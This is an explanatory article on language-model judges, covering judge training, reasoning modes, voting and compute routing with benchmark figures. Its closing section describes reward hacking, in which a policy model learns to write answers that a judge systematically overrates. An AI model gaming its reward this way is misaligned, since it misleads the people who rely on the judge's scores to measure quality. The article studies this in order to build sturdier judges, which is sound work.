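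RubricBench, which includes deliberately misleading pairs, is the hardest of the recent tests and covers both trained and prompted judges. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 outperformed RM-R1's 32B judge, the same order as in the March 2026 table. But even Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about four pairs in ten when it wrote its own criteria.

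## What does judge training add to a model that can already reason?

Judge training usually makes a reasoning model a better judge. The gains tend to be largest when the right verdict depends on a standard the model had no way of knowing, such as which stories Reddit users vote for, and smaller when the verdict depends on finding an error. In one large test of code judging, a trained judge did worse than the model it started from.

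### A judge that lost accuracy on code

Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges on CodeJudgeBench, their benchmark of programs, repairs and unit tests, where guessing gives 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 82.1%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, scored 67.7% without any judge training, and the RM-R1 judge trained from it scored 62.6%. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model of the same size from Alibaba, scored 76.4%.

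The 14B models allow a closer comparison because three of them started from the same distilled model and then went through reinforcement learning on different tasks.

| 14B model | What it practiced | Programs | Repairs | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | (starting model) | 64.2 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 64.7 |
| RM-R1 | judging pairs of answers | 65.5 | 67.8 | 56.0 | 63.1 |
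| DeepCoder | solving coding problems | 65.9 | 68.5 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | solving maths, then coding problems | 72.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 73.9 |

AceReason gained nine points as a judge without being trained to judge. DeepCoder gained only about one, so training a model to solve problems doesn't guarantee that it will judge better.

RM-R1's results on code tasks fit a shortage of the right kind of training code better than a shortage of code in general. Jiang and colleagues suspect that judges like RM-R1 were trained on too little code, because their data mostly reflects general human preferences. That can't be the whole explanation, since RM-R1's training data included thousands of pairs of working and buggy programs. RM-R1 also holds up best at choosing between two programs, the task those pairs resemble. The 14B judge gained a point there, and the 32B judge lost one. Both lost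 the most on unit tests, where the 14B judge dropped 5.0 points and the 32B judge dropped 8.3.

The comparison is also flawed because the trained judges used their own prompts and sampling settings. The general models were prompted to write a reference answer before comparing the two candidates, while RM-R1's prompt for this version doesn't require a solution, so some of the gap may come from the prompts.

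Other results suggest that RM-R1 has problems besides missing difficult bugs. On the easy repair pairs, the 32B judge was wrong 10.2% of the time, compared with 2.7% for its starting model, but the two were about level on the hardest pairs of programs. The judge also tended to prefer whichever answer came second, which would lower its score even on pairs it could judge correctly. When Jiang and colleagues removed the comments from the programs in a separate test, RM-R1's two judges lost 3.1 and 2.5 points, more than any of the other ten models, and QwQ lost nothing. RM-R1 may therefore rely more on the comments' descriptions of the code. The test didn't include the starting models, so this reliance may not come from judge training.

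### J1 compared with a distilled reasoning model

The J1 results reported by Whitehouse and colleagues are more favorable to judge training. J1's 70B judge shares a base model with DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which learned to reason by imitating 800,000 examples from R1.

| Benchmark | Llama 70B, prompted | R1-Distill-Llama 70B, prompted | J1 70B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 65.9 | 66.1 | 66.3 |
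| PPE, checkable answers | 65.7 | 71.1 | 72.9 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 48.6 | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval, right in both orders | 52.2 | 54.6 | 69.3 |

General reasoning was enough for most of the improvement on PPE's checkable questions and on RM-Bench. The distilled model gained 5.4 points on the PPE questions, compared with J1's 7.2, and 11.3 points on RM-Bench, compared with J1's 13.2. On the last three benchmarks in the table, it gained at most a fifth as much as J1.

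Consistency is probably one reason, since two of those benchmarks require the right verdict in both orders and J1 trained on both orders. A judge's average accuracy equals the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half the share on which its verdict changes when the order is swapped. On JudgeBench, J1 averages about 71% and changes its verdict on about a fifth of the pairs. The distilled model gets only 46% right in both orders, so it would have to change its verdict on half the pairs to match J1's average. More likely, it is both less accurate and less consistent than J1.

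Whitehouse and colleagues ran RewardBench with each pair of responses in a single order, so consistency across orders can't explain J1's lead there. J1 scored 14.3 points higher than plain Llama on safety and 12.7 higher on hard chat, but only 5.3 higher on reasoning. Safety scores depend heavily on a benchmark's criteria for refusals, and the hard-chat pairs resemble J1's training data.

On human votes, which J1 never saw in training, neither kind of training made much difference.

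This comparison is between two ways of teaching a chat model to reason, so it doesn't directly measure what judge training adds to a model that already can. J1's later 32B judge is closer to that case, and judge training raised its starting model's average score by 3.5 points.

### Learning someone else's standard

Judge training made a much larger difference in the creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues. They started with a 4B model that could already reason and measured how often its judgments agreed with labels from a model trained on Reddit votes. GRPO raised agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%, while training the 4B model to imitate the reasoning of the larger Qwen3-32B raised it only to 64.7%.

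The improvement took little data. In a separate run, the score rose from 59.7% at the start to 68.7% after 150 training steps and 82.3% after 300. Each step used 16 prompts, for a total of about 4,800. The judge probably learned which qualities the labels favor, because comparing a few thousand pairs of stories is unlikely to make a model a much better reasoner. Judges that output only a verdict also improved substantially, though reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

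The judge learned the labelling model's preferences, which matched the votes only 79% of the time. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the trained judge would match the votes in about 69% of cases (0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21), up from 56% before training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues separated the effect of training from the effect of reasoning in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They tested Qwen3-8B on pairs of answers, with and without reasoning. The labels came from gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, so a verdict counted as correct if it agreed with that model's. All figures are percentages.

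| Qwen3-8B as a judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| Trained | 90.0 | 94.8 |

Training adds about ten points to a judge's score and reasoning adds about five, each with or without the other. The two seem to help in different ways, since a model that already reasons would otherwise gain less from training.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-14B score single answers from 0 to 9 without reasoning. They measured how closely its scores agreed with those of gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. The untrained judge's agreement was 41.7. Giving it criteria that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request raised this to 60.9, and training it without the criteria raised it to 87.8. Combining training with the criteria raised agreement only about two points further, to 89.7, presumably because the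 trained judge had already learned most of what the criteria would have told it.

### Does training also improve checking?

These results suggest that judge training mainly teaches a model what counts as a good answer in a domain, and does less to improve its ability to check whether an answer is correct. RM-R1's weak results on code and stronger results elsewhere are consistent with this. The experiment by Su and colleagues is a good test of the idea, because they trained judges from a chat model and from a reasoning model on the same maths, code and safety data. These are the judges' scores on RM-Bench.

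| 7B judge | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, prompted | 85.1 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Same model, trained | 96.8 | 64.8 | 53.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, prompted | 78.3 | 82.5 | 56.7 |
| Same model, trained | 92.0 | 91.3 | 60.6 |

Judge training raised both models' safety scores by 12 to 14 points, and the trained chat model scored higher than the trained reasoning model. In maths, the untrained reasoning model beat the trained chat model by almost 18 points. Some of that lead comes from the base model, since DeepSeek built the distilled reasoning model on a version of Qwen specialized in maths. Still, judge training fell far short of compensating for weak mathematical reasoning.

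RM-R1's 7B judge, which starts from the same distilled model, shows a similar pattern in Su and colleagues' tests. Judge training added 6.0 points on RM-Bench's safety pairs, 1.6 on maths and nothing on code.

But training adds more than preferences. It halved the reasoning model's error rate on RM-Bench maths, from 17.5% to 8.7%. Across several benchmarks, Su and colleagues' specialist judges, each trained on one subject, improved on that model by 13 points in maths, 11 in code and 16 in safety. Safety still gained most, but maths and code have definite answers, and their gains are too large to attribute to preferences alone.

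*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of both kinds. Salesforce trained the paper's FARE judges on 2.5 million examples covering chat, safety, maths, code and software tool use. The larger judge starts from gpt-oss-20b, which can already reason.

In When2Call, one of FARE's tests, the judge has to decide whether an assistant should call a tool, answer directly, ask a follow-up question or decline. The right choice depends largely on convention. Training raised the larger judge's score from 61.3% to 76.7%. The smaller 8B judge scored 80.3%, compared with 75.8% for GPT-5, but on JudgeBench it scored only 55.7%, compared with GPT-5's 84.9%. FARE's training data included preference pairs made for When2Call, so its judges were trained on the benchmark's own conventions.

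In ProcessBench, the judge has to check a maths solution divided into steps and find the first wrong one, or report that there is none. Training raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 73.9 to 84.4, almost level with GPT-5's 84.6. Xu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, so longer reasoning alone might have produced some of that gain.

When the 20B judge had to give its verdict without any reasoning, its ProcessBench score fell from 84.4 to 73.3, but its When2Call score rose from 76.7% to 89.1%. A judge can apparently apply a learned convention immediately, but it needs to work through a solution to find the mistake.

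FARE's results also help to test Jiang and colleagues' explanation for RM-R1's weakness on code. On CodeJudgeBench's unit-test pairs, where RM-R1 lost most, FARE's training raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 11.7 points. Further training on 15,000 pairs from AceCoder, a collection of good and bad programs, added another 10.5. Together these gains raised the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders from about 34% to 56%, where guessing gives 25%. So more code data does help a judge that can reason. By contrast, AceCodeRM-32B, a scalar reward model trained on 89,000 AceCoder pairs, averaged 55.3% on CodeJudgeBench by Jiang and colleagues' more lenient measure, which is not much better than guessing on that measure.

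Judge training can teach a model a standard and also improve its checking, but the improvement in checking depends more on how well the model reasons and on whether the training data contains similar errors. Training on chat preferences would probably do little to help a judge notice the missing "or equal to" in the time-slot function, while training on programs that fail at the edges of their specifications has a better chance of helping.

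### Is reinforcement learning the active ingredient?

Xu and colleagues trained FARE without reinforcement learning. They had the current model write four judgments of each example, kept one correct judgment at random, and trained the model to imitate it. They dropped examples with no correct judgment, then repeated the process on fresh examples with the updated model. Unlike in GRPO, the model learns nothing directly from wrong judgments. They chose this method because it takes less compute and is more stable than reinforcement learning when there are millions of examples.

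The resulting 20B judge beats J1's 70B judge by 4.3 points on JudgeBench, 1.5 on PPE's checkable questions and 7.8 on RM-Bench. Much of that lead comes from the starting model, since prompted gpt-oss-20b was already within about a point of J1 on the first two benchmarks and seven points ahead on the third. FARE's training added 4.9, 2.7 and 0.6 points, respectively. So a developer can get a strong judge without reinforcement learning, but these results don't show whether reinforcement learning would have done better with the same model and data.

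J1 offers a more controlled comparison with EvalPlanner, an earlier Meta judge that used the same training pairs and starting models but learned through two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of better and worse judgments and doesn't write new ones as it improves. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| Judge | EvalPlanner, DPO | J1, reinforcement learning |
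|---|---|---|
| 8B | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| 70B | 73.2 | 75.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the small judge's score by nearly six points and the large one's by about two. J1 and EvalPlanner also used different prompts, but J1's developers found that an EvalPlanner-style prompt made little difference to J1.

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale found much less benefit. They trained their reasoning judges to imitate the reasoning and scores of gpt-oss-120b, then trained them further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They report that this second stage helped mainly by reducing malformed outputs, such as judgments that repeated themselves or never stopped, from 5 to 10% of outputs to less than 1%.

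The reward may help to explain this. For a predicted score ŝ and a correct score s, both from 0 to 9, it is

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

and an unreadable score earns −1. A judge that is off by one point still earns 0.99, and one that is off by three earns 0.89. In any group that contains an unreadable judgment, the difference between readable and unreadable outputs therefore dominates the comparison, and small differences in accuracy hardly count.

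Fixing a judge's output format can look like better judgment in a results table. Suppose a judge is right 94% of the time when it gives a readable verdict, but 8% of its outputs are unreadable and count as wrong. Its score is 86.5%, and fixing the format alone would raise it by more than seven points.

The repairs also took a lot of compute. Imitation took roughly 160 to 240 A100 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning took 640 to 1,280. A developer with a good set of judgments to imitate might first try remedies that need less compute, such as running the judge again whenever its output is unreadable.

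Judges trained with reinforcement learning alone agreed with gpt-oss-120b nearly as well as judges that also went through the imitation stage. The 4B judge's agreement was 85.1 without the imitation stage and 85.9 with it, and the 8B judge's was 86.0 without it and 89.3 with it. This small difference mattered much more when the judges were used to train other models.

Imitation worked much better here than for Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing judge, which gained less than five points from it. A likely reason is that the judges in Liu and colleagues' study imitated the model that had supplied the labels, so the reasoning they copied contained the standard they had to learn. The creative-writing judge imitated an ordinary Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning contained no special information about what Reddit users vote for. When no teacher model can supply the standard, the judge has to learn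 it from the labels.

Raychev and colleagues also tried STaR, a method related to FARE's, in which a model trains on its own reasoning when it leads to the right verdict. It reached only 60.7%, barely better than no training. The low starting accuracy may explain this. A judge that picks the right story 60% of the time might know the answer in 20% of cases and guess in the rest, which would make two-thirds of its correct verdicts lucky. Most of the reasoning it trains on would then be unrelated to why the verdict was right. At 90% accuracy, which gpt-oss-20b nearly reaches on RM-Bench, only one correct verdict in nine would be lucky.

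GRPO also rewards lucky guesses, but because it penalizes wrong guesses too, the rewards and penalties roughly cancel out for reasoning that is right only half the time. Over many samples, the judge therefore learns to prefer reasoning that predicts the label.

Su and colleagues combined the two approaches by training three specialist judges with GRPO and then using them to train a single student model. The student averaged 79.5% over 12 sets of test pairs, compared with 79.1% for the specialists, each tested on its own subject. A judge trained directly with GRPO on the same mixture of subjects did worse than the student. It scored 78.7% on RM-Bench, compared with the student's 81.3%, and 69.0% on JudgeBench's maths and code, compared with 73.1%.

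When the specialists assessed the student's judgments, they could also read written criteria for the subject, such as checking that a program behaves correctly. The student never saw these criteria, but when the teachers worked without them, its accuracy was 1.7 points lower and its judgments were about a fifth shorter. Detailed feedback from a skilled teacher can evidently train a judge better than rewards for verdicts alone, but producing the teachers in this case required reinforcement learning.

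## Can more thinking at the time of judging replace training?

Training a judge takes labelled examples and a lot of compute up front. A developer can avoid this by taking a general model and using more compute on each judgment instead. They can turn on the model's reasoning mode, let it reason for longer, or ask it several times and combine the verdicts. Reasoning often makes up for a lack of judge training when the judge checks maths or code, but it helps much less with safety, factual knowledge and matters of preference. Combining verdicts usually adds only a few points, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

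### The same model with reasoning on and off

Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. The same weights can judge the same pairs with and without a long chain of thought, so differences in size or training can't explain the result. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on three sizes of Qwen3, none of which had any judge training, using pairs from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

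| Qwen3 judge | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Tokens written with reasoning on (off = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19.1 |
| 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 |
| 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 |

With reasoning on, the 8B judge made about a third fewer errors. The prompt asked for a short explanation before the verdict even with reasoning off, so this compares a little reasoning with a lot of it.

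The smallest model gained the most from reasoning but also needed the most extra computation, and a larger model would have used computation more efficiently. The 4B judge with reasoning off was more accurate than the 1.7B judge with reasoning on. The 4B model uses a little over twice as much computation per token, but if the two models' short explanations are about equally long, it needs roughly an eighth as much computation in total as the 1.7B judge with reasoning on.

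The averages hide large differences between subjects. Zhang and colleagues found the biggest gains in maths and coding, where they also took the least extra computation. Results on safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. Three of their cases help explain the pattern.

Judging one pair of maths solutions depends on counting the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 8. With reasoning off, the judge preferred the solution that had miscounted the contribution of 49, because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning on, the judge did the calculation and found the mistake.

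In a medical pair about testing a patient's sense of vibration, reasoning led the judge to switch from the right response to the wrong one. With reasoning off, it had chosen the right response partly because that response was more detailed and committed to a single option, so it was probably lucky. With reasoning on, it settled on an option involving a 128 Hz tuning fork, which wasn't the labelled answer, and built its argument around that mistaken belief, which more reasoning didn't correct.

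In the third pair, one response attributes Mars's red color to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge chose correctly in both modes, so the extra tokens did not improve its verdict.

### What else could the compute buy?

A developer with spare compute could also use it for a longer prompt or several votes. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on RewardBench, using small Qwen3 models without judge training. The models saw each pair of responses in both orders. The table gives the 4B model's accuracy in percent and its average compute relative to a plain prompt.

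| Qwen3-4B judge | Compute | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.0 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Three votes | 3.0 | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| Seven labelled examples in the prompt | 8.2 | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.4 | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| Rubric in the prompt | 1.3 | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
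| Reasoning mode | 1.8 | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

On the reasoning section, which consists of maths and code, voting among three short judgments added less than a point for three times the compute. Reasoning mode, in which the judge works through the solution once, added 19 points for about two and a half times the compute.

Safety is the exception, since a rubric raised the safety score by 11 points and reasoning mode raised it by less than four. The gap was wider for the 1.7B model, which scored about 72% on safety with reasoning and 84% with a rubric. The rubrics describe what a proper refusal contains, penalize hedging, and cover the opposite error of refusing a harmless request. A model has to be given a particular policy to follow it, because it can't work the policy out by thinking harder. However, Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for each part of the benchmark, so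 the judge received guidance tailored to the test. They report no score for a judge with both a rubric and reasoning.

Reasoning also made the 4B judge more consistent. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places rose from 83% to 91%. J1's training used a special reward to encourage this kind of consistency. But reasoning wasn't enough for the 0.6B judge, which was too weak and stayed slightly below 50% on hard chat and safety even with reasoning on, no better than guessing.

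The compute figures here are much lower than the token ratios in *Reasoning Is Not Free* because they count all the arithmetic, including the work of reading the request and both answers. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 tokens, then writes 200 with reasoning off or 1,280 with it on. Reasoning makes it write 6.4 times as many tokens, but the total it processes rises only from 1,200 to 2,280, or 1.9 times. Which figure matters depends on how the developer is charged. The increase in waiting time is closer to the token ratio, because a model reads a prompt all at once but writes one token after another.

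### Paying for reasoning only where it helps

If reasoning helps on some pairs and not on others, a developer could switch it on selectively. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen3 models whether they needed to reason, but the answer was yes at least 99.5% of the time.

They therefore trained a separate router, a small neural network that sees a numerical summary of the request and the two answers and decides which mode to use. Their method, called RACER, looks for the most accurate policy whose average cost stays within a budget. Leaving out some refinements, the router learns to switch reasoning on when

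(a_on − a_off) > λ × (c_on − c_off)

Here a is the chance of a correct verdict in each mode, c is the number of tokens it uses relative to the short mode, and λ is the penalty on computation. During training, λ rises while the router is over budget and falls towards zero while it is under.

Suppose the router applies a penalty of 0.02 for each extra unit of computation. For a pair of programs, reasoning might raise the chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 85% and use 9 extra units. The gain of 0.25 exceeds the total penalty of 0.18, so the router turns reasoning on. For a safety pair, reasoning might raise the chance from 88% to 90% and use 3 extra units. The gain of 0.02 is less than the total penalty of 0.06, so the router leaves reasoning off.

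The clearest published figures come from a test with two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the ordinary chat model and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.0 |
| RACER, budget of 2 | 79.4% | 2.1 |
| RACER, budget of 3 | 80.9% | 2.9 |
| Random choice of mode | 76.1% | 3.2 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.1 |

With a budget of 2, the router cost half as much as always using the reasoning model and scored within a point of it. With a budget of 3, it scored slightly higher than the reasoning model, which is possible because the chat model gets some pairs right that the reasoning model gets wrong. The two models were trained differently, so the 12.6-point gap between never and always reasoning can't be attributed to thinking alone. The costs also exclude the model that produces the numerical summaries. In the Qwen3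 tests, that model has 4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the smallest judge.

A router can fail when the work it handles in use differs from its training examples. If it is trained on safety pairs that take little computation to judge and is then given long programs, it may exceed its computing budget. RACER prepares for this by giving more weight to difficult training examples. In the benchmark tests, a pair that the judge got wrong counted about 2.7 times as much as one it got right. Another setting gives more weight to examples that take more computation. When Zhang's team trained a router on safety pairs and tested it on pairs that took more computation, this setting kept the router within budget but lowered accuracy somewhat.

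Routing still requires labels. The benchmark router learned from 40,000 labelled pairs, each judged in both modes, whereas J1's training set has 22,000. A router takes much less compute to train than a judge, but a developer who already has that many good labels could also train the judge.

### Does longer reasoning help?

The RM-R1 paper tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, limiting its judgments to 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB rose with the limit, and the paper concluded that judges do better with long reasoning chains.

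But the developers trained a separate judge for each of the five token limits, using the same data and the limit that judge would face in the test. The judge limited to 512 tokens had to learn to decide quickly, while the one limited to 8,192 could make long checks throughout its training. The improvement might come from thinking longer during the test, from training with longer judgments, or from both.

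Testing one finished judge at all five token limits would hold training constant, but it could also be unfair, because a judge that has learned to write 5,000 tokens may not reach a verdict within 512. A full answer would require testing all 25 combinations of training limit and test limit.

Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Reasoning Model*, came closer to separating the effects of training and thinking time. They trained judges by reinforcement learning, again starting from models distilled from R1, and then varied how long the trained judges could think. The judges were more accurate when they thought longer, but this doesn't show that untrained judges would gain as much.

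How a judge uses its tokens also matters. *Beyond Length Scaling* compares two styles of reasoning of similar length. A "breadth" judge goes through many criteria (824 tokens on average), and a "depth" judge solves the problem first and then assesses the answers against its solution (702 tokens). Both start from Qwen3-8B, as does the ordinary judge in the table, which was trained on unstructured reasoning. The scores are percentages of correct verdicts, averaged over parts of five benchmarks.

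| Judge | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixture (Mix-GRM) | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After the imitation stage, the breadth judge was better on preference tasks and the depth judge was better on correctness tasks. Reinforcement learning then removed the depth judge's disadvantage on preference, but the breadth judge remained six points behind on correctness even though it writes more. These results are stronger evidence for solving the problem first than for listing many criteria.

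In one of the paper's examples, the question is which of several chemical reactions is most likely. The wrong response confuses the order of potassium and magnesium in the reactivity series, but it analyses more of the options. The breadth judge rewarded it for being comprehensive, while the depth judge worked out the answer and chose the other response. In another example, a user asks a question in Japanese and one response is in English. The breadth judge had language among its criteria and detected the mismatch, which the depth judge missed while concentrating on the history.

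Training taught Mix-GRM when to use each style of reasoning. After the imitation stage, its reasoning had the intended structure for the task 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 95%, although the reward depended only on the verdict. Similarly, DeepSeek-GRM's judgments grew longest on reasoning tasks during reinforcement learning, barely changed in length on chat and became slightly shorter on safety. In both cases, training led the judge to use its tokens where they helped, which a prompted model with a fixed style of reasoning may not do.

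### When does voting help?

Voting looks very powerful on paper. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and its votes are independent, so that a mistake in one vote says nothing about the next. The chance that at least three of five votes are right is

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 84%

A real judge's chance of success varies from case to case. Another judge might be right 90% of the time on two thirds of its cases and 30% of the time on the rest, which also averages 70%. Five votes raise its accuracy on the easier cases to 99% but lower it on the harder ones to 16%, for an overall accuracy of 72%.

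| Number of votes | Right 70% of the time on every case | Right 90% on two thirds of cases, 30% on one third |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 71.5% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 69.9% |
| 33 | 99.2% | 66.9% |

The second judge does best with three votes. More votes mostly make its usual mistakes more certain, and nine votes are no better than one. If the time-slot function is in the harder third, the judge will miss the bug in most attempts, so the majority will approve the code.

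Training can change this. If it raises the judge's accuracy on the harder cases from 30% to 60% and doesn't change it on the rest, a single verdict is right 80% of the time instead of 70%, and a majority of five votes is right 89% of the time instead of 72%. Voting now adds nearly nine points instead of less than two, because the judge gets the hard cases right more often than not.

### What real judges gain from votes

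DeepSeek's researchers measured the gain from eight votes for several judges built on the same base model, Gemma-2-27B. The scores are averages over four benchmarks. Voting uses sampled judgments, so the second column of scores is the baseline for its gain.

| Judge | One judgment, greedy | One judgment, sampled | Eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise baseline | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| CLoud, a critique plus a separate number | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
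| DeepSeek-GRM, imitation only | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 |

DeepSeek-GRM gains 2.7 points from eight votes, while the pairwise baseline gains 0.6. Both went through the same imitation stage and then the same kind of reinforcement learning, except that the baseline could use only pairs in the second stage. So reinforcement learning alone isn't enough to make voting help much.

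The form of the output is a likely reason for the difference. The baseline only picks the better answer, so a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one. DeepSeek-GRM's total scores show how strong the preference is. When the researchers replaced the baseline's choices with the probabilities it assigned to them, its gain rose from 0.6 to 1.1 points. CLoud gained least because its score hardly changes from run to run, even when its critique does.

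These gains are all far smaller than independent votes would produce. If a judge is right 68% of the time, the majority of seven independent votes would be right about 85% of the time. DeepSeek-GRM reached only 70.6% with eight votes, so most of its errors must recur from one judgment to the next. The pairwise baseline did slightly worse with eight votes than with one greedy judgment.

J1 shows that the benefit of sampling more judgments can depend on the form of the output. On PPE Correctness, 32 votes raised the 70B pairwise judge from 72.9% to 73.7%. The 70B pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately, went from 65.0% to 74.8% when Meta's researchers averaged 32 scores. Much of that gain comes from breaking ties. A single pointwise judgment gave both answers the same score in 13.7% of pairs, and breaking those ties at random would have raised accuracy to about 71.9%. The remaining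 gain of about three points is still larger than the pairwise judge's 0.8. This is useful for a reviewer who has only one piece of work to assess, though the average score still has no fixed meaning.

The gain on code is less certain. J1 reports 81.9% on programming questions when scores are averaged over several judgments, up from 60.7% for a single judgment. But its five subject scores average 77.8, not the reported 74.8, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. If only the code score is wrong, the correct figure is about 67%.

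With 32 judgments, both versions of J1 still score lower than a single judgment from DeepSeek-R1, which scores 76.5%. If the 70B pairwise judge writes about 500 tokens per judgment, as most of the smaller J1 judges do, 32 votes take 16,000 tokens. It uses nearly twice as many parameters per token as R1, so R1 would have to write about 30,000 tokens on one pair to use as much compute. On questions with checkable answers, one long judgment by a strong reasoner is therefore a better use of compute than many short ones by a trained judge. However, votes can run in parallel, so eight need not take much longer than one.

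Voting works better when the judge is already very accurate. Shi and Jin (2025) used reinforcement learning to train *Heimdall*, a judge that decides whether solutions to competition maths problems are correct. Training raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 94.5%, and repeated sampling raised it to 97.5%. Sampling removed more than half of the remaining errors, which suggests that many were random. Yet five independent votes would have given 99.8%, so even this judge consistently got some cases wrong.

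### Where thinking can take the place of training

RewardBench's four sections give a rough idea of where reasoning is enough without training. The table compares the untrained 4B model from Jayarao and colleagues' study with two much larger trained judges.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on, no judge training | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |
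| RM-R1 32B, from a chat model | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| J1 70B | 96.1 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 94.9 |

On maths and code, a small reasoning model did as well as two trained judges with 8 and 17 times as many parameters, but it was behind on safety and further behind on hard chat. The scores come from different papers, and RewardBench's maths and code pairs are fairly easy, so similar reasoning scores don't mean that the three models would do equally well on difficult work. However, DeepSeek found a similar pattern in its own comparison. On a sample of RewardBench, prompted R1 scored 95.6 on reasoning and 73.3 on safety, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 83.8 and 88.0.

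For maths and code of moderate difficulty, a developer should therefore try a model with reasoning switched on before training anything. The case for training is stronger for hard problems. Heimdall gained 32 points from training on competition maths, and Su and colleagues halved a reasoning model's errors on RM-Bench's maths pairs. On such problems, training and thinking complement each other, because the judge has to reason at length and learn which checks expose a mistake.

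Training is harder to replace when the verdict depends on somebody's preferences, because a judge can't work them out by reasoning alone. If someone can write the standard down, as with a safety policy, putting a rubric in the prompt may be enough and cost less than training. If the judge lacks knowledge, a larger model or a reliable reference answer is more likely to solve the problem than longer reasoning.

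A developer can easily test whether voting is worthwhile before adopting it, by running the judge ten times on each of 100 pieces of work with known verdicts. If most of the errors are on pieces that the judge gets wrong in two or three runs out of ten, a few votes will remove many of them. If most are on pieces that it gets wrong in eight or nine runs, more votes will make the results worse, and the developer needs a better judge.

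## Which judges hold up when another model is trained to please them?

No kind of judge holds up reliably. A model trained on a judge's verdicts often learns to write answers that the judge overrates. Researchers have seen this with reasoning and non-reasoning judges, both trained and untrained. More capable judges tend to hold up better, but a high score on a fixed benchmark doesn't guarantee that a judge will. Two large studies from 2026 reached conflicting results on whether reasoning helps.

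### Why a fixed test can mislead

A benchmark tests a judge on answers that nobody wrote with that judge in mind. But the policy, the model trained on the judge's verdicts, keeps changing its answers to earn more reward. If the judge's scores rise but the quality of the answers doesn't, the policy is reward hacking.

How well a judge holds up depends on whether its errors follow a pattern. Suppose a judge gets 30% of its verdicts wrong at random. A correct answer then earns the reward 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, so the policy still does best by being correct. Now suppose a second judge gets only 2% of its benchmark verdicts wrong, all because it always approves one kind of wrong answer. If the policy can solve 40% of its problems, trying to solve them earns an average reward of 0.4, while giving that kind of wrong answer earns 1. Training will make that kind of answer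 more common, until the judge is wrong about most of what the policy writes, despite its 98% score on the benchmark.

A judge can also fail by overlooking an error. If it never detects the missing "or equal to" in the time-slot function, the agent gets no reward for adding it.

A judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers, even when that model wasn't trained to please the judge. Jiang and colleagues gave 12 judges pairs of programs from CodeJudgeBench. The judges averaged 79.5% accuracy on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably in part because the problems Gemini fails on are harder.

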